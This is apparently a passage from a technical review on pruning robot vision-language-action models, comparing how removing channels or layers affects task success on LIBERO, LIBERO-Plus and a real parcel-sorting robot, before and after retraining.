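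Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiment supports their view. They removed channels from OpenVLA's language model, then trained it with LoRA for 10,000 steps. They measured success on LIBERO-Spatial before and after retraining. The full model scored 84.7% without extra training.

| Channels removed | Most changed | Random | Least changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.3% / 85.8% | 12.2% / 86.0% | 1.5% / 86.5% |
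| 50% | 20.5% / 84.1% | 0.0% / 82.2% | 0.0% / 81.0% |
| 80% | 0.0% / 80.7% | 0.0% / 77.6% | 0.0% / 76.4% |

When 20% of the channels were removed, the model scored almost the same after retraining whether the cut had moderately harmed it or destroyed it. The final score is therefore very weak evidence of what the removed channels did. The ranking still mattered slightly for larger cuts. At 80%, removing the most changed channels and removing the least changed ones led to scores about four points apart.

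Deleting whole layers without retraining also severely damages a model. When Sun and colleagues removed four layers with high input-output similarity from a finished OpenVLA-OFT model, its success on Goal fell from 98% to 78%. Removing eight reduced it to 18%. Nguyen and colleagues found that deletion compressed GR00T-N1.5's hidden states into a narrow range, and that fine-tuning then nearly restored their original spread. Both models had been using the deleted layers, which became unnecessary only after retraining.

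The best argument for Sun and colleagues' test is that retraining doesn't always restore the performance lost when layers are removed. It didn't for the vision encoders. The difference between the vision and language results shows which parts of the model the training data can replace. In their main experiment, they removed the layers before the model had learned LIBERO, so the shortened model was learning the tasks for the first time, as the full model was, and not recovering a lost ability. It learned them at least as well as the full model.

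The two sides are therefore answering different questions. Sun and colleagues' test shows whether a smaller model can learn the task, which is what someone who is going to fine-tune anyway needs to know. Someone who wants to shrink a finished model without training it needs to know which parts the model currently uses, and recovery after retraining can't show that. Likewise, INTERLACE's retraining of a shortened VLM shows what the remaining layers can learn, not what the deleted ones did.

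The number of layers that look redundant also depends on how much training follows. On LIBERO-Spatial, Sun and colleagues' OpenVLA-OFT model reached 97.2% with two language layers, while Lin and colleagues' search selected a 24-layer model that reached 92.8%. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA corrections for 50,000 steps, whereas Lin and colleagues mainly trained a small adapter at the cut and the parts that read the robot's position and produce its movements. This difference in training probably explains much of the gap in layer count, although Lin and colleagues' search lasted at most six rounds, so a shorter model might also have passed.

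Lin and colleagues also found two shortened models, each missing a different set of layers, whose ranking reversed after the same retraining. The model that performed better immediately after deletion performed worse after retraining. Performance immediately after deletion is therefore an unreliable guide to which shortened model will be best once retrained.

A model that fully recovers its performance on LIBERO after layers are removed can still do worse under other conditions. Sun and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, camera angle, instruction wording and other conditions. Average success after training fell from 81.4% to 77.6% with half of the 18 language layers removed, and to 68.8% with 16 removed. Changes to the arm's starting position caused the largest loss, larger than that from reworded instructions. Success under those changes fell from 60.3% to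 49.7% with half the layers removed, and to 36.1% with 16 removed.

Tests on a real parcel-sorting robot gave similar results. In one of two layouts, the full model succeeded in 63.3% of grasps, the model with half its language layers in 65.0%, and the model with two language layers in 55.0%. In the other layout, under green light, the two-layer model succeeded in 35% of grasps and the full model in 50%, though each figure comes from only 20 grasps. The removed layers evidently helped the robot cope with unfamiliar conditions, and training on the standard tasks did not make up for their loss.
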